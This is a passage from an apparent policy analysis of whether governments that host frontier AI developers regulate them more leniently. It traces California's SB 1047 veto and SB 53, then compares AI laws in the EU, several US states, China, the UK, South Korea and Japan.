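The Senate first passed SB 1047 in May by 32 votes to 1, with seven members not voting, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The Assembly passed it in August by 48 votes to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which lists the votes by name. Press counts differed. Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9 that evening, and CalMatters (2024) later gave 48 to 15. The 41 was an early count, and The American Prospect noted at the time that the full tally would follow that night. A bill needs at least 41 votes to pass the 80-seat chamber, so the early count may also be why ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* said the bill had "squeaked by".

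Opposition grew over the summer. Assembly committees approved the bill by 8 to 0 in June, 9 to 1 in early July and 11 to 3 in mid-August, and the Senate accepted the final version by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy. Wiener was softening the bill during those weeks, so the campaign against it probably explains the growing opposition better than its text does. Still, only a quarter of the Assembly members who voted opposed it.

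### Did politicians near the industry oppose the bill?

California's frontier developers are concentrated in San Francisco and Silicon Valley. Nine of the Assembly members who voted represented parts of San Francisco, San Mateo or Santa Clara county, and eight of them supported the bill. They included both members from San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and Marc Berman, whose district covered Google's home city of Mountain View. Evan Low, who represented a central Silicon Valley district and was running for Congress at the time, was the only one of the nine to vote against it.

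Several members of Congress campaigned against the bill, although they had no vote on it. On 15 August, eight House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom to ask for a veto. The signatories, listed in a follow-up letter to the Assembly's speaker (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024), were Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. A day later, Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco, called the bill "more harmful than helpful" in a statement (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024)).

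The table compares Democrats whose districts included part of those three counties with Democrats from the rest of the state. It leaves out Republicans because none represented the three counties, and most Republicans who voted in the Assembly opposed the bill.

| California Democrats, August 2024 | Opposed SB 1047 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly, three counties | 1 of 9 who voted | 11% |
| Assembly, rest of the state | 6 of 44 who voted | 14% |
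| US House, three counties | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| US House, rest of the state | 5 of 34 | 15% |

Being close to the industry made no visible difference in the Assembly but seems to have mattered a great deal in the House. However, voting on the bill and signing the letter are not equivalent measures. Assembly members had to vote or be seen not to, while House members could stay silent, and many of the 31 who did may have had no opinion on a state bill. Lofgren also organised the letter and may have found it easiest to recruit members from nearby districts.

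Members of Congress also objected because they wanted to write the rules themselves. Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, and she and Eshoo argued that states should leave this subject to Congress. They added that they had defended California's privacy laws and its stricter air-pollution rules against federal attempts to override them. Privacy law imposes costs on Google and Meta, so Lofgren and Eshoo did not oppose every state rule that burdened their local companies.

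Money is another possible explanation. The American Prospect examined the 20 largest career contributors to each of Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna and found that AI companies and investors, and their employees, had given the three more than $2.7 million, almost $1 million of it from Google. But the totals include years when nobody was lobbying about frontier models, and anyone representing Silicon Valley will receive donations from people who work in technology. The magazine also reported that Pelosi's household held between $16 million and $80 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

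Others suspected Pelosi of an electoral motive, because Wiener was a possible rival to her daughter for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections". In the same interview she called California "the birthplace of AI" and said it had a responsibility to get the law right.

San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also opposed the bill. Her opposition and the House letter fit the home-jurisdiction hypothesis well. But neither she nor the members of Congress could vote on SB 1047, and the state legislators who could showed no such pattern.

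### Developers on both sides

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. So did Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in OpenAI and many smaller companies. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the United States' lead in technology. Eight organisations asked for a veto in a joint letter, which Chamber of Progress publicised in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). Two of them, the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, represent local employers.

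Anthropic instead asked for changes in July, and Wiener accepted many of them in mid-August. He dropped a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for false statements. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", and limited the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but stopped short of endorsing it.

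A San Francisco company asked for specific changes and got many of them from Scott Wiener, a San Francisco senator. This is good evidence for the modest version of the hypothesis, in which local developers weaken laws but don't determine whether they pass. It is not conclusive, because Wiener would have had reason to listen to any developer that offered detailed criticism instead of outright opposition, including one based in Paris.

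Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been covered by SB 1047, came out in favour of the bill two days before the Assembly vote, though he called it a "tough call". The bill would have imposed the same duties on xAI as on OpenAI, so his support is hard to explain as an attempt to slow a competitor that was ahead. His support also counts against the prediction that the bill would cause an exodus from California, because few executives were as willing to leave the state over its laws. Musk had moved Tesla's headquarters to Texas in 2021 and had announced in July 2024 that two more of his companies would follow.

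Supporters of the bill also cited the industry's location in its favor. In a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, one supporter called California "a natural place for that to start" because the technology had taken off there. Hosting developers can give a government expertise, direct authority over the companies and a sense that it must regulate them if nobody else does. The hypothesis, however, assumes that hosting gives a government only a reason to go easy on them.

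### Polls and their wording

Published support for SB 1047 among California voters ranged from 28% to 77%, mainly because pollsters described the bill differently. The highest figure came from a May poll commissioned by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit that co-sponsored the bill. Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor, later reported that 80% of registered voters nationally wanted Newsom to sign it (*New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047*, 2024), but most of them could not vote for or against him.

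The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran several polls. Its July question, published in *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), described the bill as requiring safety tests and creating liability for catastrophic harm. It included supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' argument that such laws would hit small and open-source developers hardest. AIPI reported the August results in *Poll*.

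The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll with the opposite result. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, first told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. He then described SB 1047 as a law that could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and added that companies might leave and take jobs with them. He gave respondents no argument for the bill. Hardly any small start-ups would have met its cost thresholds.

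In September AIPI wrote a new poll question with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University who had criticised the bill. The question mentioned the audits, the state board and the Attorney General's powers, and gave both sides' arguments (AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*).

| Date in 2024 | Poll | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | AIPI | 59% | 20% |
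| 4–5 August | AIPI | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | Rosenblatt, promoted by the California Chamber | 28% | 46% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI with Ball | 62% | 25% |

The September poll deserves the most weight because an opponent of the bill helped to word it. It suggests that a majority of Californian voters liked the bill once someone had explained it. The Chamber's poll is more useful for testing how voters respond to the exit threat than for measuring their opinion of the bill. Respondents read that jobs and investment might leave and saw no arguments for the bill, yet fewer than half opposed it.

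Tech workers, who had the most to lose if companies left, supported SB 1047 by 64% to 17% in July (AIPI's *New Poll*). There must have been few of them among the poll's 1,000 respondents, and the margin of error for the full sample was 5.2 points. If one in ten respondents worked in technology, the margin for that group would be about 16 points, still too small to reverse the result.

The veto went against public opinion as far as anyone had measured it, but Newsom probably risked little. AIPI acknowledged that voters cared less about AI than about other issues. As Olson's theory predicts, the few companies that strongly opposed the bill had more influence than the many voters who mildly supported it.

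### Threats to leave California

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, copied to Newsom and every Assembly member, OpenAI (2024) described itself as "a San Francisco-based company" and predicted that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state "in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". It mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security. It left states a role in matters such as biased hiring software, deepfakes and the building of data centres.

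Lofgren had made a related threat on the companies' behalf in her letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that firms might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". To show that this was "not entirely speculative", she cited Meta's decision to withhold an advanced model from Europe.

Wiener usually replied that the law would apply to anyone doing business in California, which answers the threat to incorporate elsewhere but not the threat to withhold models. A company could have avoided the law's duties by withholding its models from the state, but it would have had to give up business in an economy that would rank about fifth in the world if California were a country.

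OpenAI predicted that skilled workers would leave California, which is harder to rebut. Wiener called the talk of an exodus of talent "nonsensical", according to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California’s AI bill threatens US innovation*, and said that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision" of the bill in its letter (PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*). OpenAI had indeed mostly argued about who should regulate. But Wiener's point about legal coverage does not address the prediction about workers, because an engineer may follow investors to another state even if the law applies in both places.

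There was little evidence that AI developers would leave California. Unnamed sources said OpenAI had paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices, but it could easily resume them. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) publicised an analysis predicting that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or move. That is hard to believe, because the bill would have covered only a handful of developers. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that the idea was "complete nonsense".

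A company's threat to leave California can still work if the governor has more to lose by ignoring it than by giving in. Newsom would have got little credit for a safety law that prevented an accident, because nobody would have seen the accident, but he would have got a good deal of blame if even one famous company had left.

### Access to the governor

By late August the opponents had lost in the legislature and turned to Newsom. The American Prospect, citing Fast Company, reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney to lobby Newsom for a veto. Kinney is a friend of Newsom's. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California, also hired a lobbyist with close ties to the governor.

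This is more direct evidence of personal access than national lobbying budgets are. But it doesn't show what the lobbyists achieved, and a company from anywhere can hire a governor's friend, though local investors probably knew better whom to hire.

Opponents could also take encouragement from a deal Google had reached with the state that same August, which replaced a proposed tax on large platforms, meant to fund local journalism, with voluntary contributions. But Google did not need to be a local company to win such a deal, since it had won a comparable compromise in Canada in 2023 after threatening to remove news from its search results there.

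### Reading the veto message

In his veto message, Newsom mentioned the state's 32 leading AI companies but did not give their presence as a reason for the veto. He mentioned them just before saying that he takes "seriously the responsibility to regulate this industry". His objections, later in the message, concerned the bill's design.

Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 was its scope. The bill covered models based on the cost and computing power of their training, but he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so a law covering only large models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting.

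Newsom's other main objection was that rules should follow an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and how that is changing, and he did not think SB 1047 did. Lofgren had made much the same complaint, and she praised the veto the day he issued it (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

In the message, Newsom also rejected industry arguments. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He disagreed with the argument, central to OpenAI's case, that California had no role in national security, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He did not mention companies leaving. His only clear economic argument was half a sentence about possibly "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good".

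Taken literally, the objection about scope is an argument for a wider law. A bill that covered small models and judged systems by their use would have looked more like the AI Act and burdened many more Californian companies, so a governor who wanted only to protect local industry could have found a more convenient objection. But calling a bill too narrow is also an easy way to reject it without appearing to side with the companies it would regulate.

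Newsom also signed laws that imposed duties on the same developers. The Assembly voted 73 to 0 for SB 942 on the day it passed SB 1047. SB 942 requires companies with popular AI systems to help people detect AI-generated images, video and audio. Newsom signed it that September, along with a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. By his own count, he signed over a dozen AI bills in 30 days. So he was willing to regulate companies based in California, at least when the cost to them was modest.

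### What Newsom had said before the veto

His earlier remarks were more openly about the industry. In May 2024 he told an AI summit in San Francisco that too much regulation could put the state in a "perilous position". On 17 September, at a Salesforce conference in the same city, he said he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. He said California dominated AI and he wanted to keep it that way. He also said he felt responsible for addressing the more extreme risks.

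These remarks show that Newsom was thinking about the industry's future in California twelve days before he vetoed the bill, but not that he would have signed it without that concern. He had reason to stress his concern for technology companies at a technology conference, and to stress the bill's faults when writing to the senators who had passed it. Each audience heard the reason it was most likely to accept, though he may have been sincere about both.

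The speeches and the veto message do agree that California's lead was worth protecting. Newsom would not have put the 32 companies near the top of the message if he had wanted to hide that motive. It is reasonable to conclude that the industry's location was one of his reasons. His later decision on SB 53, a different bill on the same companies, makes it easier to judge how much location mattered.

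### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Soon after the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for the analysis he had found missing. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. The group's final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow it, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

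Some of SB 53's duties apply to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | No ban; developers must publish a report on each new model |
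| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Customers of large computing clusters | Operators must identify them | Nothing |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

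Most of what Wiener dropped would have let the state, an auditor or a court overrule a developer's judgement about safety. Under SB 53, a large developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, but it must write its policy down, publish it and follow it. SB 53 also has lower penalties: a developer just large enough for the heavier duties risks $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of its annual revenue. Under SB 1047, a first serious violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train could have cost the developer about $10 million.

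Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it. In August 2025, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they followed the EU's code of practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. After the signing, OpenAI and Meta responded favourably. Andreessen Horowitz remained critical, although SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies with large revenues, which excludes most of the start-ups the firm invests in.

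SB 53 requires roughly what the leading developers were already doing. In a statement on the bill, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener said that several California-based developers had designed "industry-leading safety practices", and that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". Such a law requires little change from those developers and mainly binds competitors that might otherwise do less. The industry's location plausibly affected the outcome, because the duties that became law were ones local companies could accept. But those practices were also the best-known model available, and lawmakers in a state with no developers might have copied them too.

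Newsom's signing of SB 53 also casts doubt on one of his reasons for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 selects models by the computing power used to train them, with the same basic threshold as SB 1047. It leaves out smaller, specialised models and applies regardless of whether a system is used in a high-risk setting. He had criticised SB 1047 for these same features. He may have changed his mind after reading the experts' report, but his objection to the scope can hardly have been decisive if he accepted the same scope a year later. His objection about evidence is more credible, since he had commissioned the evidence and SB 53 followed it.

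The remaining large difference between the two bills is how much they required of developers. This supports the view that concern for the industry influenced the veto, but not the claim that a government with many developers in its jurisdiction won't impose binding rules on them at all. When Newsom signed SB 53, his office pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, the same fact that had introduced his veto of SB 1047.

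Federal and EU policy had changed as well as the bill's text. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, so the federal action that Newsom had hoped for looked less likely. By August 2025 the AI Act's duties for GPAI models applied to every developer that sold in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to report incidents and to submit a written safety framework to regulators, a close equivalent of the published framework that SB 53 requires. They therefore already had to bear much of the cost of complying with SB 53. It was easier for Newsom to regulate his state's industry in 2025 partly because the EU had already regulated it.

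## Governments with and without frontier developers compared

The EU and California differ in many ways besides how many frontier developers they host, so comparing only those two cannot isolate the effect of location. If location drives strictness, governments that host no frontier developers should generally regulate them more strictly than governments that host many. The table compares nine governments as of December 2026.

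| Government | Developers with headquarters there | Binding rules for frontier models | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Mistral | AI Act: basic duties for all GPAI models, more for the systemic-risk tier | Adopted 2024; duties apply since August 2025 |
| California | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | SB 53: published safety frameworks, incident reports | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
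| New York | None of the leading ones | RAISE Act: close to SB 53 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois | None | SB 315: close to SB 53, plus annual independent audits | Signed July 2026; first duties from January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| US federal government | All the American developers | No statute | Voluntary accord signed September 2026 |
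| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, which Google owns | None | No bill as of September 2026 |
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI | Rules for all public generative AI services, with no separate frontier tier | In force since August 2023 |
| South Korea | Naver, LG and others, some way behind the leaders | AI Basic Act: risk management for the largest models | In force since January 2026 |
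| Japan | None at the frontier | AI Promotion Act: no penalties for companies | Passed in 2025 |

The rows overlap because developers based in California are also based in the United States. The state laws cover any developer whose models people in California, New York or Illinois can use, wherever the developer is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

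### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. Earlier versions would have required outside evaluations, protected whistleblowers and stopped developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk. The final text does none of this, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules and proposals in 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the fines were also reduced.

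Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments brought the law close to California's SB 53 and used the same thresholds for the heavier duties. They also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so the duties may still grow.

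New York, which has no leading developer, cut its bill back to match the law of California, which hosts most of them. This is hard for the home-jurisdiction hypothesis to explain. A supporter could say that Hochul had a local interest to protect, because several developers have offices in New York City. But developers also have offices in Brussels and Dublin, so if an office were enough to make a government lenient, the EU and Ireland should be lenient too.

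Illinois fits the home-jurisdiction explanation better. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. From 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the law. From 2028, it must also hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other.

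No other state requires such audits, which check only whether the developer has complied with the law and its own safety framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that a developer could fully follow its framework and still release something risky (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

The Illinois vote doesn't show whether legislators find it easier to overrule developers based in another state, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. The main objection to the audits came from TechNet, a network of technology executives, which said there were no established standards for auditors to apply.

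Illinois also acted later than California and New York. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos, a model that could find very large numbers of software vulnerabilities, and the bill's House sponsor mentioned it at the signing. New worries about such models may explain the bill's audits as much as the absence of local developers does.

Most of the other 47 states have no frontier developer either, and most have passed no comparable law. CSIS describes a Michigan bill with compulsory audits as far from approval. In 2026, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety protocols and incident reports, but he plans to reintroduce it (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Having no developers removes a reason not to regulate without giving a legislature a reason to do so. A small state also has less leverage, because a company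 loses little by withholding its products there. Illinois lawmakers estimated that their state, California and New York together made up about 40% of the American AI market.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress, whose members represent the whole American industry, has passed no law on frontier models. Some Republicans used a 2025 budget bill to try to ban state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

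President Trump then turned to executive action. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a light national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws. None of these measures is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

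The Justice Department had more success in Colorado. National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the state's law on AI in decisions such as hiring, its first intervention in a state AI case. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May 2026, before the court decided the case. Colorado has no frontier developer, although the original law would also have burdened many local employers.

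On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force, whereas Illinois had made similar measures compulsory less than three months earlier.

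The lack of a statute, the voluntary accord and the attempts at override all fit the hypothesis. But the industry was based in the United States both when President Biden issued his reporting order in 2023 and when President Trump revoked it in 2025, so the change of president explains that change of policy better than location does.

The Trump administration has also restricted an American developer when it saw a danger to national security. After Mythos, the White House considered requiring government review of models before release. CSIS reports that the White House settled for a voluntary scheme in June 2026, but in the same month issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

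No state law lets officials suspend work on a dangerous model, but Congress may pass one that does. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts introduced in July 2026, would give the Secretary of Commerce that power over a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would also require independent audits and incident reports.

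Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the two sponsors' earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Trump could veto the bill. If it became law, the federal government would have one of the strictest laws in the table while hosting more leading developers than any other government.

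### China and party control

China hosts the largest group of leading developers outside the United States. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), independent assessments by mid-2026 put China's best systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. Yet China had binding rules for generative AI in August 2023, before the EU had agreed on its own rules.

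Those rules apply to generative AI services offered to the public in China. Providers must prevent illegal content and uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service. These duties contradict the idea that a government with many developers will not impose binding rules on them.

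China's rules address different risks from the American laws. The 2023 rules have no computing threshold and no specific duties on biological weapons or loss of control over a model. They are closer to China's regulation of the press and the internet than to California's SB 53, and the Chinese government was censoring internet companies long before the country had frontier AI developers.

In China, party control weakens several of the mechanisms that might make a host government lenient. A Chinese company cannot fund an opposition candidate or campaign openly against a law, and would struggle to move abroad without the state's consent. Officials showed their power in November 2020, when they stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, shortly after its founder Jack Ma had criticised financial regulators. Hosting the companies makes this kind of control easier.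 It may also make strict rules more attractive to the party, because a chatbot that millions of citizens use is a political risk.

But the party also wants a strong AI industry, and its rules for generative AI became milder between the April 2023 draft and the final version in July. The draft covered research and development, while the final rules exempt companies that do not offer a service to the public. Regulators also replaced a requirement that training data be true and accurate with a duty to take effective steps to improve the data, and removed specific fines.

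This softening is consistent with *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), which reports that Chinese AI rules emerge from repeated consultation among mid-level officials, academics, companies and think tanks, despite the appearance of central control. Party control therefore seems to reverse the mechanism for political speech, while the wish for economic growth still favours lighter rules. China is evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis but is compatible with the modest claim that local developers weaken laws without preventing them.

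### The United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier models. It relies on existing sector regulators, as Prabhakar and colleagues describe, and on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but a government update on AI in September 2026 still listed no bill to create them.

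Britain's restraint in regulating AI fits the hypothesis if ministers regard Google DeepMind as a British company. If they regard it as part of Google, Britain is a counterexample, because a country with no leading developer of its own should have found it easy to regulate. Ministers may also have wanted to stay close to American policy. Prabhakar and colleagues note that neither Britain nor the United States signed the declaration at the 2025 AI summit in Paris.

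South Korea's developers are well behind those of the United States and China, and its government funds domestic companies in the hope that one will catch up. It nevertheless has a comprehensive AI law, the AI Basic Act, which requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP to identify and reduce risks over the life of the model. Korean developers have trained far smaller models, so in practice the duty would fall on foreign companies first. A government protecting domestic companies it hopes will catch up might choose such a threshold, but Korean officials may simply have adopted the 10^26 figure from Biden's order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

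Japan has no frontier developer, so the simplest form of the hypothesis predicts a strict law. But according to Prabhakar and colleagues, its AI Promotion Act relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. Officials may hope to attract foreign developers or build a domestic one. Either hope could explain the light approach, but without evidence that it shaped the law, this explanation only adjusts the hypothesis to fit the result.

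### Counting laws, duties or fines

The simplest measure is whether a government has binding rules at all. If DeepMind counts as British, four of the nine governments host leading developers: California, the US federal government, China and the United Kingdom. Two of these four have binding rules, compared with four of the other five (all except Japan).

The difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but it could easily be due to chance. If the three governments without binding rules were drawn at random from the nine, at least two would be hosts in 34 of the 84 possible draws, or about 40%. The difference disappears if DeepMind counts as Californian, as it does under the definition of a developer's home used above. Two of the three host governments then have binding rules, as do four of the other six.

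CSIS does not rank the laws numerically, but its comparison allows some of them to be ordered by the duties they impose. The comparison covers none of the four countries outside the EU and the United States. The table combines CSIS's findings with the texts of the laws.

| | AI Act (EU) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the heavier duties | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
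| Independent checks | Not in the Act; a voluntary code requires outside evaluations, with exceptions | None | None | Annual audit |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, through a separate EU law | Yes | No | Yes |
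| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The AI Act imposes the broadest duties. CSIS found that it covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the state laws. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen more above 10^25, so the EU's stricter tier would have covered roughly six times as many models as a 10^26 threshold. These figures are estimates because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. The EU's voluntary code also covers harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation, while the state laws deal only with disasters.

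Illinois's law is the second strictest, after the EU's, because of its audit requirement, which is stricter than the EU's. California's and New York's laws are hard to rank against each other, since New York has the shorter reporting deadline but California protects whistleblowers. The two strictest of these four laws therefore come from governments with few or no leading developers. New York also has no leading developers, but its law is no stricter overall than California's.

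The ranking changes again if it includes bills that legislatures passed but governors vetoed, and California's SB 1047 would probably come first. Experts told CSIS that even Europe's firmest supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time, yet it passed the legislature in California, the state with the most developers.

The EU differs from the other governments more in its fines than in the duties it imposes. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is 200 times the maximum for a repeat violation in Illinois or New York and 600 times the maximum in California. South Korea has the lowest maximum among the governments that can fine a developer under an AI law. China is hard to rank because its strongest sanction is to suspend the service. The EU's maximum is the highest, as the hypothesis predicts, but the difference between California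 and the other two states is trivial for companies of this size.

### Copied texts and the most useful comparison

These governments did not decide independently. Illinois and New York both modelled their laws on California's SB 53, which CSIS suggests had a "lock-in effect" on later bills. The same experts and companies also took part in several places. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's code. A separate Illinois bill would have accepted a developer's agreement to follow the EU's safety requirements as compliance with one of the bill's own duties.

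Biden's order influenced negotiators on both sides of the Atlantic, according to CSIS. Chun and colleagues report that the EU's threshold of 10^25 was a compromise between factions that wanted 10^24 and 10^26. Because governments borrowed so much from one another, the nine compared here provide fewer than nine independent tests.

The effect of developers' location is also hard to separate from the effects of wealth, legal tradition and party control. In 2024, private AI investment was $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom, according to figures in Prabhakar and colleagues. A country with as much capital as the United States has more developers and probably a stronger business lobby in general. Japanese officials have long relied on guidance in many industries, so they might have preferred a light AI law even with several frontier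 developers at home.

California, New York and Illinois are the most informative comparison because they differ less in these other respects. They are large, rich states under the same constitution, Democratic governors signed all three laws, and the laws use the same thresholds. The duties in the laws differ most clearly on independent audits, which legislators proposed in all three states. California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before passage, New York legislators removed theirs from the RAISE Act, and only Illinois kept one.

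New York's law is about as strict as California's, and Illinois's is stricter mainly because it requires a yearly audit. If location had a strong effect of its own, both should have been much stricter than California's. Both states borrowed California's text, so the comparison may understate how strict their laws would have been otherwise. Even so, the three state laws differ much less from each other than any of them does from the AI Act, so most of the difference between the EU and these states probably has a cause other than location.

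## The EU since 2024: a larger Mistral and fears for competitiveness

When negotiators settled the AI Act in December 2023, no European developer had a model near the threshold for its strictest duties. By October 2026 Mistral had probably trained one above it. This allows a comparison of the EU before and after the law came to bind a European company, under the same institutions and legal tradition. If officials accepted strict duties mainly because foreign companies would bear them, we would expect them to have softened those duties as Mistral grew. But American trade policy, European worries about the economy and the abilities of AI models also changed in those years, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of Mistral's growth.

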